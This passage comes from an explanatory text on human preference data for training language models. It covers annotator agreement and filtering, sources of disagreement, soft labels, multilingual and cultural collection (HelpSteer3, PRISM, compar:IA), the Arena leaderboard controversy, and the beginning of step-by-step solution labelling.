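4. Average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number. The average is 1.67, which becomes 2.

The filter turns a three-to-two split into a fairly strong preference, with the second response labelled "better". Averaging all five scores would have given 0.2, which rounds to 0, and NVIDIA would have left the sample out of reward model training.

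Discarding the two dissenters' scores is reasonable if they were careless. But if the responses contain code, the person who gave −3 may have been the only one to run it and find that the second response crashes. In that case, the filter removes the best-informed judgment. An expert could review a sample of the discarded scores to estimate how often this happens. Some discarded scores may also reflect differences of opinion rather than errors.

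The filter also affects the kappa of 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3. In the example, the five annotators form ten pairs. Four of those pairs agree on which response is better, three among the annotators who preferred the second response and one among those who preferred the first. The filter keeps only the three annotators who preferred the second response, which raises agreement from 40% to 100% even though no one changed their rating.

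If five people flip coins to choose between two responses, at least three of them will always make the same choice. A lab that keeps only three matching labels for each sample will therefore measure perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, even though nobody read the responses.

HelpSteer3's filter is less extreme because its scale has six scores and some samples had only three annotators. With three annotators there is no outlying score to drop, but removing samples with large disagreements still raises kappa. Wang and colleagues credit the high kappa of 0.89 to strict recruitment, the removal of poor annotators and this filtering, but don't measure how much each contributed. The 0.89 therefore describes the consistency of the labels that NVIDIA kept. NVIDIA would have to calculate kappa from all the scores before filtering to measure how much its annotators originally agreed.

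## Disagreement between annotators

Two people who compare the same pair of responses usually agree about 60% to 77% of the time, so a lab that gives each pair to several people can expect many conflicting labels. How the lab should handle them depends on why people disagree, which can't be determined from the agreement rate alone.

### How often people agree

An agreement rate depends on whose labels the researchers compare and what they remove before calculating it. The table compares three early OpenAI and Anthropic projects with later ones. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a training method that treats safety separately from helpfulness. *RMB* (2024) is a benchmark for reward models, and *HREF* (2024) is a benchmark for instruction following.

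| Project | Who is compared | Agreement rate | Selection or filtering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 72% | Ties removed |
| | Annotators with researchers | 77% | Ties removed; one model's summaries only |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% | Ties removed; one model's summaries only |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% | Screening for agreement with researchers |
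| | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% | No screening |
| Bai and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | About 63% | Weakest preferences removed |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with each other, on one overall judgment | 61.7% | None reported |
| *RMB* | Students with each other | 70% for helpfulness, 86% for harmlessness | None reported |
| *HREF* | Each annotator with the other three | 67.0% | Degree and 99% approval rating required |
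| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students per pair, with a "no preference" option | 59% | None |

Anthropic's agreement rate was low, at 63%, even though dropping the weakest preferences should have raised it. Its loose guidelines and light screening may explain this. Agreement also depends on the difficulty of the pairs. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best annotators on the easiest.

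Filtering raises agreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs on which their student annotators differed most, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. In a 2024 study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues used every original label, including those NVIDIA had left out of HelpSteer2, and found a weighted kappa of 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. Both are far below the 0.89 NVIDIA reported for HelpSteer3 after filtering. Ratings of single responses can be just as inconsistent. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses. Agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32 on a similar scale.

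### What 73% agreement could mean

Suppose that every pair has one better response, that each annotator finds it with probability a, and that annotators make mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 73% gives a = 0.84, so each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are:

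a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.93

A majority of five would be right 97% of the time.

Results from the summarization project are close to what this arithmetic predicts. Its annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and on the pairs that several people had labeled, single annotators also agreed with researchers 72% of the time. On the same assumptions, a majority of three should agree with a researcher 78% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues found 77%.

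The close match doesn't prove that each pair had a right answer, because the numbers would be the same if every pair divided people 83 to 17 on a matter of taste. The result does count against the possibility that people agreed on an obvious 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. That would also produce 72% agreement, but voting would not have helped.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. One annotator chosen at random picks the short answer 60% of the time, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time. Adding votes makes the label match the larger group's preference more reliably, but it doesn't make the label more correct, and the preference of the other 40% almost disappears from the data.

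A real dataset probably mixes facts and taste. If 55% of pairs had a right answer that each annotator found 95% of the time, and the other 45% divided people 60 to 40, overall agreement would again be 73%. Voting would correct most of the mistakes about facts while hiding the preferences of a large minority on matters of taste.

### Mistakes, unclear prompts and different tastes

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% to 80% of summary comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. One person may have pointed out an error that the other missed, although people can also give up a real preference during a discussion.

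Zhang and colleagues tried to find the other causes. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses, unless all the preferences were slight. This described 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each response had someone who strongly preferred it. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, including these:

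| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Answers of 356 and 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself and the other displayed a command prompt |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
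| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | A wrong method for a problem in number theory |

The percentages overlap because a pair can have several causes. The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

The table is good evidence that reasonable people could disagree about many of these pairs, but weaker evidence about why the annotators did. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length decided anyone's choice. A careless click leaves no trace in the text, so it would be easy to mistake for a difference in taste. The researchers themselves found the causes hard to classify, with a kappa of just under 0.6. To separate taste from carelessness, they would have needed annotators to judge the same pairs again.

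### Different readings of a criterion

Two annotators can also disagree because they interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on.

Crowdworkers for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about the safety of model responses, at first judged whether an answer was safe and ranked the alternatives in one sitting. They disagreed about whether a false answer counted as harmful, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers had to throw away much of the ranking data, which they blamed on criteria that were too simple. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after they redesigned the task. Because those checks compared annotators with researchers, part of the gain may come from annotators learning what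 the researchers wanted.

Splitting a question into separate criteria can reduce disagreement. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of judgments about helpfulness and 66.5% of those about safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to combine the two. People may agree that one response is more useful and the other is safer, yet disagree about which is better overall. Asking separate questions lets the developer set that trade-off during training.

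More precise definitions can make labels more consistent but less sensible. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a study of television violence whose designers worked hard to get annotators to agree. The resulting labels were consistent, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

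Kraus and Kroll suggest deciding how to treat disagreement by how subjective the task is. If annotators count the words in a document, any disagreement means someone made a mistake. If they identify what an image shows, guidelines settle most cases, but some remain ambiguous. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own beliefs, and researchers should keep the disagreement. This approach is hard to apply to preference data because one comparison can involve all three kinds of judgment. Two poems may differ in whether they have the 14 lines the user asked for, whether they count as sonnets, and whether they are moving.

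### When there is no settled preference

Annotators may also have no opinion but choose a response because the form requires a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude, a term from research on opinion polls. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

Four tests of consistency have been proposed. Two of them, showing an item again later and reversing the order of the responses, resemble the repeated items that labs use as a quality check. The other two are rewording the item and asking about several items that involve the same value.

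Some people in the PRISM dataset rated exactly the same text more than once and gave it different scores. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers found 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common either problem is. Random scores for a greeting could also be due to carelessness.

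An annotator's rating can change when a prompt is reworded. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

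Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency when they found that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores. This is a questionable test because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who rates a question about a banker's college degree at 5 and a request for schoolchildren's personal details at 95 is making a sensible distinction, but would seem less consistent than someone who rates both at 95. The measure may therefore favor people who call everything in a theme harmful, which would help explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher.

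The 18.6% figure appears to add two separate results together. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, which would be about 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and panels from the less consistent half reversed 11. Since the less consistent annotators also changed verdicts, much of the effect could come from drawing small panels from a different half of the group.

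Consistency tests cannot detect annotators who interpret a criterion differently from others but apply their interpretation consistently. Someone who thinks "helpful" means "comforting" could pass all four tests. To find such differences, a lab can interview annotators about their choices or check whether particular items divide groups that otherwise answer alike. The tests also require enough answers from each person. The least demanding version that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend requires 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, nearly as many judgments as the average HelpSteer3 annotator made in total.

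### Whether unstable choices are still useful

One reply is that training doesn't need stable preferences. Someone who chooses response A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent as a score difference of ln 3, or 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object that the formula cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to the wording or order of the responses.

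When annotators without an opinion choose at random, their labels favor neither response, so they slow learning but don't push the reward model in a particular direction. If these annotators share a habit, though, their labels can bias it. Suppose 30% of annotators have no opinion and choose the longer response 80% of the time, while the rest are evenly divided. The longer response wins 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59% of comparisons, so the reward model would learn to favor length even though the annotators with a real preference are evenly split.

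Stiennon and colleagues found some support for keeping uncertain labels. Their reward models became less accurate when they left out labels that annotators had low confidence in, and leaving out annotators with poor agreement didn't help. But if the labels used to measure accuracy reflected the same annotator habits as the training labels, a model could score well by learning those habits. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

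### Majority votes and discarded pairs

A majority vote is justified when the question has a right answer, such as whether a date is correct, and annotators make different mistakes. It is also reasonable when the guidelines are meant to settle the question. For training data, though, spreading the judgments over more pairs may be better. On the assumptions behind the 84% figure, a label with accuracy a carries information roughly proportional to (2a − 1)². Three single labels on different pairs provide 3 × 0.68² = 1.4 units, while one majority label from three people provides 0.86² = 0.74.

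This helps explain why OpenAI usually bought one label per comparison for both summaries and InstructGPT. Voting is more useful for test sets and gold items, where each label has to be right. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that single labels don't show where annotators disagree. They also suggested that when a response mainly affects a minority group, a lab might give more weight to annotators from that group, which an ordinary majority vote does not do.

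Discarding pairs that annotators disagree on wastes many useful labels. Three annotators who are each right 84% of the time will split two to one on 3 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 40% of pairs. Discarding these pairs raises the accuracy of the remaining majority labels from 93% to 99%, but the discarded majority labels would have been right 84% of the time, as often as a single annotator's. If the disagreement is about values, discarding the pairs also removes the subjects on which the model most needs guidance.

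Removing contested items from tests is easier to justify. Zhang and colleagues examined WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, and found 21 contested prompts where one response complied and another refused. The judge always preferred the response that complied, so the benchmark penalized models for a cautious policy that some people would want.

### Soft labels and models of individual annotators

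A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each response. If q is the share who chose the first response and P is the reward model's prediction that it wins, then

loss = −q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

With q = 0.6, the loss is smallest when P is 0.6, whereas a majority label would push P toward 1. Training on every annotator's label separately has the same effect as using q as the label, because the average loss is identical.

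Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with majority labels and with a model that predicts an average score and how much people's scores vary. They tested whether each could predict annotators' choices and pick out strongly contested pairs. The second test measures how often a method ranks a contested pair above an uncontested one, so random guessing scores 0.50.

| Reward model trained on MultiPref | Accuracy in predicting choices | Score for detecting contested pairs |
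|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 |
| Average and variation | 66.4% | 0.62 |

Using every label made the Bradley-Terry model less confident even on pairs where annotators agreed, with its average prediction falling from 79% to 67%. Its predictions still didn't show which pairs were contested, because a prediction of 60% might mean that people are divided or only that the model is uncertain. Predicting the variation separately helped without reducing accuracy, but a score of 0.62 is too low to rely on for any single pair.

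Soft labels also don't guarantee that the finished model will reflect the split. A 60 to 40 division corresponds to a score difference of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, reinforcement learning with a penalty of β would, if it fully reached its objective, produce them in the ratio

short answers / long answers = exp(0.41 / β)

Only β = 1 preserves the original 60 to 40 split. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, which turns that split into a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1. Soft labels are therefore justified when a lab wants to know where people differ, but the lab must decide separately how the model should respond to those differences.

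Modeling individual annotators requires many labels from each person and makes most sense when tastes are stable and the product can adapt to each user, for instance by giving shorter answers. Xu and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels so that other researchers can study disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite work by Poddar and colleagues in which reward models that inferred users' tastes did 10% to 25% better than existing methods. However, Poddar and colleagues used simulated disagreements, which are probably tidier than real ones.

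There may be less to gain with a uniform workforce. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their annotators and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new annotators and 72.4% for those in the training data, so most of what the models had learned also applied to the new annotators. OpenAI had screened all of these annotators for agreement and given them the same guidelines, so a more varied group would probably show a larger gap.

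Individual models are also a poor way to handle facts, since a user who believes a false claim still needs the right answer. Sometimes a lab has to choose one policy for everyone, such as when to refuse a dangerous request. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues a binding ruling by majority vote but publishes the dissenting opinions. A lab could likewise train on one decision and keep the minority's labels and reasons, so it could revisit the policy without collecting the data again.

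## Collecting across languages and countries, and from volunteers

Most of the campaigns described so far collected comparisons in English. A lab that wants its model to answer well in Korean or Polish can translate its English data, collect new comparisons from speakers of the language, or train in English and hope that the results carry over. Recruiting fluent annotators is not enough, because people who share a language may live in countries with different customs.

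### Translated and native prompts

Translating prompts is cheap, and it lets a lab compare languages because everyone judges the same requests. But the prompts still cover only what English speakers asked about. A question about tipping in New York, even in perfect Polish, may not be one that many people in Poland need answered, and an English collection is unlikely to include a question about a Polish tax form. Translations also tend to have an unnatural style, known as translationese.

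For the PLLuM project, Kocoń and colleagues had 33 trained annotators write most of the prompts, including questions about Polish government services and political disputes. The researchers translated others from English datasets and adapted them to Poland. By October 2024, the project had 57,374 preference pairs from 10,985 prompts.

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tested whether judgments by native speakers improve a model's answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They took questions from existing datasets and asked international students to add more. People rarely ask about customs they take for granted, so the students used online posts about culture shock for ideas. Nine models answered each question, and native speakers scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fit the culture.

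DPO training on these judgments raised the small model Gemma2-9B's score from 6.49 to 6.89 on Chinese culture and from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arab culture. The judgments worked better than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large, some translated from English. However, the general datasets were not about culture, so the advantage could come from the questions as much as from the native judgments. To separate the two, the researchers could have had an English-trained reward model label the same answers. Mistral-7B hardly improved on Japanese culture (2.34 to 2.35), which suggests that preference training cannot make up for cultural knowledge a model lacks.

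### When "helpful" means different things

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a letter to their manager. Annotators in one country may find a blunt list of faults helpful, while those in another find it rude. If 80% of the comparisons come from the first country, where 90% of annotators choose the blunt response, and 20% come from the second, where only 10% do, the blunt response wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of all comparisons.

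If the countries speak different languages, the reward model can learn both preferences, because the language of the prompt shows which one applies. If they share a language, the model may have no way to tell the two groups apart, and will learn to favor bluntness for everyone. Translating the guidelines more carefully would not help, since both groups understood the word "helpful".

Experiments on related judgments have found such differences. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) found that both annotators' region and their personal moral views affect what they consider offensive. Native speakers of the same language can also disagree completely. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated responses from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, and each of the 50 most disputed responses received both a 1 and a 5. The researchers attributed a few of these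 conflicts to annotator error. The 50 cases show that one native speaker per language is not enough, but they don't show how common such conflicts are, because they were the most extreme ones.

Splitting the criterion can help here too. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), annotators judge separately whether a response is safe and whether it suits the local culture, because a safe response can still break a religious taboo or a rule of etiquette. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) isolates style by showing annotators five replies that convey the same idea and asking which would be most appropriate in the culture they grew up in.

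### The multilingual part of HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3 has 8,063 multilingual samples in 13 languages. Chinese makes up 30%, or about 2,400 samples, and Korean, French and Spanish about 10% each. Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian make up just over 2% each, or fewer than 200 samples per language. The dataset has no Arabic or Hindi. These proportions follow the ShareGPT collection, not how many people speak each language. NVIDIA did not distinguish between Simplified and Traditional Chinese when it chose the prompts.

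The annotators were all fluent in the language they judged. They followed the standard guidelines, plus a rule to penalize responses in the wrong language. Shared guidelines make the labels easier to combine, but they also apply one definition of helpfulness to all 13 languages.

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual samples and another on the general, science and code samples, which are in English. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the multilingual model scored 82.4% and the English model 79.9%. The multilingual model was also much less biased toward long responses. Both models scored a short good response higher than a short bad one about 85% of the time. When the bad response was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's to 78%.

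The English reward model was nevertheless better for training a chat model. It raised the chat model's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. These tests do not measure the quality of answers in Chinese or Korean, so they can't show whether the multilingual data helped speakers of those languages.

### Whether preferences carry over between languages

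In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, studied how far preference training in some languages improves a model in others. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into 22 other languages. For each translated prompt, one model answered in the target language, and another answered in English and had its answer machine-translated. A reward model then picked the better response.

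They trained Aya 23 8B, a small multilingual model, on different mixtures of this data, using both DPO and the reinforcement learning method RLOO. The table shows the trained model's win rate minus its loss rate against the original version, in percentage points, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. "New languages" are those missing from the preference data.

| Preference data | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | DPO, new languages | RLOO, new languages |
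|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts in English | 2.7 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| 50,000 prompts in 5 languages | 4.7 | 18.6 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| 50,000 prompts in 23 languages | 9.9 | 16.0 | – | – |
| 230,000 prompts in 23 languages | 11.2 | 16.4 | – | – |

Training on English preference data alone improved the model slightly in other languages. With RLOO, spreading the same number of prompts over five languages more than doubled the gain, even in the 18 languages not in the data. When only about 2,000 of the 50,000 prompts were in English, the model's win rate in English rose from 47.5% to 53.0% with RLOO but fell from 52.0% to 44.5% with DPO.

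The way the researchers made the pairs may explain part of the benefit. The reward model rejected the translated answer 91% of the time, so the pairs in other languages largely taught the model not to sound translated. English pairs could not teach this, because their answers needed no translation. Sounding natural is an improvement, but it is different from learning what people in another country prefer. No person labeled the pairs, and the test prompts avoided questions tied to a particular culture, so the experiment shows that general habits of good answering carry over but does not show whether local preferences do.

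Later studies have a similar limit. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) took reward models trained on English-language Reddit preferences and tested them on similar data translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Their accuracy averaged 62% over nine tests, compared with 56% for the base model. But the labels came from Reddit's English-language forums, so the tests measure how well the models recognize those users' preferences in translation, not whether Korean, Thai or Chinese speakers share them.

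*CroCo* (2026) compared English data with translated data for training a 9-billion-parameter model in six European languages. Translated data was worse for supervised fine-tuning on example answers, lowering the Italian score by up to 7.6 points, compared with up to 4.7 for English data. Translated preference pairs did better than English ones in at least four of the six languages. In Italian, they raised the score by 3.6 points, while English pairs lowered it by 0.7. Translation may therefore be more useful for preference data than for example answers.

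A lab can also avoid collecting labels in other languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) takes a model already trained on English preferences and uses it to judge responses in other languages, with the prompts converted to English. This is cheaper than collecting new labels and may work well for clarity or accuracy. For etiquette or humor, it would apply the original annotators' tastes to countries where no preferences were collected.

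### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) worked only in English but sought a much more varied group. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They aimed to match their UK and US samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, because Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have taken most of the places. The participants were born in 75 countries.

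Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The interface hid the number so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn.

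PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. The researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words, to limit fatigue and the influence of length. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, so PRISM is a descriptive dataset. A slider records how strongly someone prefers a response, but a score of 70 from one person may mean the same as a 50 from someone else.

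People's backgrounds had some effect on what they talked about. The researchers tested for links between topics and traits such as age or region of birth, and 11% of the links were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Older people, for example, were more likely to discuss elections and travel. People who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

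The models' ranking also depended on who was judging. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this could be chance, since random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. Larger representative groups mostly made better choices for the population than smaller ones, and all-male groups tended to make worse choices for everyone else. But groups of 100 white Americans seemed to make better choices for the US population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, while leaving non-white participants worse off. A lab that looked only at average satisfaction would have missed the harm to non-white participants. Even the most popular model in the US sample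 was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it, usually alongside three others.

PRISM's participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. All of them spoke English and did online tasks for money, so those in Mexico or South Africa may be quite unlike their neighbors. The models' answers were also often too similar to reveal differences in values, as the Community Alignment study found.

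### What volunteers get instead of pay

Volunteer projects offer free access to models, a chance to contribute to something useful, or the fun of a contest, and each attracts different people. Free access appeals to people who already want to use a chatbot, a language project appeals to people who care about that language, and a contest appeals to people who follow AI closely.

OpenAssistant, which released its dataset in 2023, relied on volunteers who wanted to help build an open chat assistant. More than 13,500 of them wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, mostly in English or Spanish. They wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The messages formed message trees, in which one volunteer wrote an opening prompt, several others wrote alternative replies, and each reply could receive several follow-ups.

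Volunteers then ranked the replies to the same message. A tree can also show what might follow a rejected reply, unlike a chat that continues only from the chosen one. Volunteers also rated messages for quality and flagged spam, and moderators could remove bad contributions. Wang and colleagues, who built a competing dataset, still criticize OpenAssistant for limited quality control and simple prompts, but they note that it was the only multilingual dataset among the earlier general-purpose preference datasets they reviewed.

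Cohere's Aya community asked volunteers to write prompts and answers in their own languages. The dataset covers 65 languages, but it contains example answers, not comparisons. Guo and colleagues counted 14,210 Arabic samples, 4,909 Chinese and 3,264 Japanese, which suggests that each language's share depended more on who volunteered than on how many people speak it. Native speakers also don't necessarily write about their own culture unless asked. Only 3% of the Arabic samples, 27% of the Chinese and 18% of the Japanese were about culture, and many of the others were questions like how many hearts an octopus has.

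The French government's compar:IA website offers free access to many models. Visitors agree to the reuse of their data, type a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy used only after the visitor gives feedback. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Even at $2.80 each, the lowest price in the earlier cost estimates, 250,000 comparisons would have cost about $700,000. The government still has to pay for the models' responses.

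Visitors receive no payment, rankings or badges. They don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part, but the project doesn't know voters' ages, jobs or education, so researchers cannot reweight the votes to match the French population. Termignon and colleagues say users tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. Schools and universities also use the site heavily, which may be why science, technology and education account for about 32% of prompts. People are reluctant to enter confidential work into a site that publishes their conversations, so professional uses are probably underrepresented. Some visitors may ask short trick questions to test the models instead of asking for help they need.

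Unpaid voters have no financial reason to rush, but nothing makes them read carefully either. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed more than 137,000 compar:IA votes and found that responses with more bold text and a more varied vocabulary won more often, even after accounting for length, other features and which model wrote the response. A typical difference in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 52.6% chance. The effect on one vote is small, but it can matter in a close ranking, and adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

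The adjusted ranking was not clearly a better measure of ability, because bold text may help readers find the answer and a longer response may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

### Arena and the dispute over its votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known contest of this kind. Anyone can enter a prompt, read two anonymous responses and vote for one or declare a tie. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these votes into a public ranking, which has become important to AI companies' reputations. Developers also receive data from comparisons involving their models, so the same votes can be used to both test and train models.

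Hiding the models' names is a defense against loyal fans and cheats, but it fails if a voter can recognize a model by its style or get it to reveal its maker. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 battles against equally rated opponents, and someone adds 500 fake wins. On the scale these rankings commonly use, its rating rises by

400 × log₁₀(5,500 / 5,000) = 17 points

If 100 models appear equally often, each is in 2% of battles, so a cheater would need to see about 25,000 battles to find 500 with the right model. That is impractical by hand, but feasible for a program on a site without strong checks. Requiring accounts would make this harder, but would also discourage honest visitors.

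Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined advantages developers could gain without fake votes, using data on about two million battles among 243 models. Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions of a model are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real, but readers can't tell how much is luck if the developer publishes only the winner's score.

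Access to the votes was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses prompts from Arena, so this is good evidence that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-style questions. The test does not show that the model improved equally elsewhere, or how much any company gained by training on its own share.

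Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to Arena and thought one of them appeared too rarely. The researchers disclosed this interest and accepted that private testing can be legitimate. They proposed publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

Arena's organizers rejected the charge of unfairness. They said that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that Arena was not treating one company unfairly just because another chose to run more tests. This is a reasonable response to the complaint about unequal access if smaller developers had the same opportunity, but it doesn't address the statistical objection, because selective publication would inflate scores even if every developer could do it.

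PRISM's participants ranked GPT models much lower than Arena's voters did, and some open models much higher. Kirk and colleagues suggest this could be because PRISM had more varied participants, more conversations about values or different incentives. For labs, popularity on Arena is therefore weak evidence of what people who don't use the site would prefer.

### Contributing labels and having a say

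Volunteers and annotators can supply millions of judgments without any control over what happens to those judgments. Arena's voters influence a ranking, but they do not decide which developers receive the data or what those developers train on it. Kirk and colleagues call participation in such projects "thin", because the people who provide feedback usually do not share in the profits or other benefits. In their view, effective participation requires "being asked and being heard".

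A more representative sample includes more kinds of people, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on their answers. Having a say would mean having some control over the questions and over how the answers are combined, as under Coyne's authority model. Volunteers might also want to refuse certain uses of their data.

The compar:IA project publishes its data under an open license, but does not give contributors that control. It withholds about 5% of conversations for privacy. Responses from proprietary models and some open-weight ones may be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. A person who votes to improve French-language AI may therefore produce a comparison that a French developer is not allowed to train on.

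The project's team also knows little about who uses the data. By early 2026, 778 people had requested access through the hosting site Hugging Face, but only 25 answered a survey about what they did with the data. About a third of those 25 used it mostly to train models. Termignon and colleagues hope to turn the service into a shared European resource with joint governance. So far, the expansion relies on agreements between pairs of partners, and the voters have no formal role in it.

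## Labeling the steps of a solution

Comparisons and votes apply to whole responses. In mathematics, people who judge a solution as a whole can miss a mistake, because wrong steps can still lead to the right answer. Some projects therefore have people label each step separately.

### When two mistakes cancel

Suppose a theater has 12 rows of 15 seats, and 30 seats are broken. How many seats can people use? The answer is 180 − 30 = 150. The table shows a faulty solution and three ways to label it.

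| Step | Check the final answer | Stop at the first error | Reject everything after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The total is 12 × 15 seats. | – | Correct | Correct |
| 2. 12 × 15 = 170. | – | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 3. 170 − 30 = 150. | – | No label | Incorrect |
| 4. People can use 150 seats. | Correct | No label | Incorrect |

The multiplication comes out 10 too low and the subtraction 10 too high, so a program that checks only the final answer marks the solution correct. Training on that label makes both mistakes more likely.

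Real models make such mistakes too. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a model was asked how many face masks someone uses in two days. It correctly worked out that the person uses 6 a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and doubled the number to get 12, the right answer.

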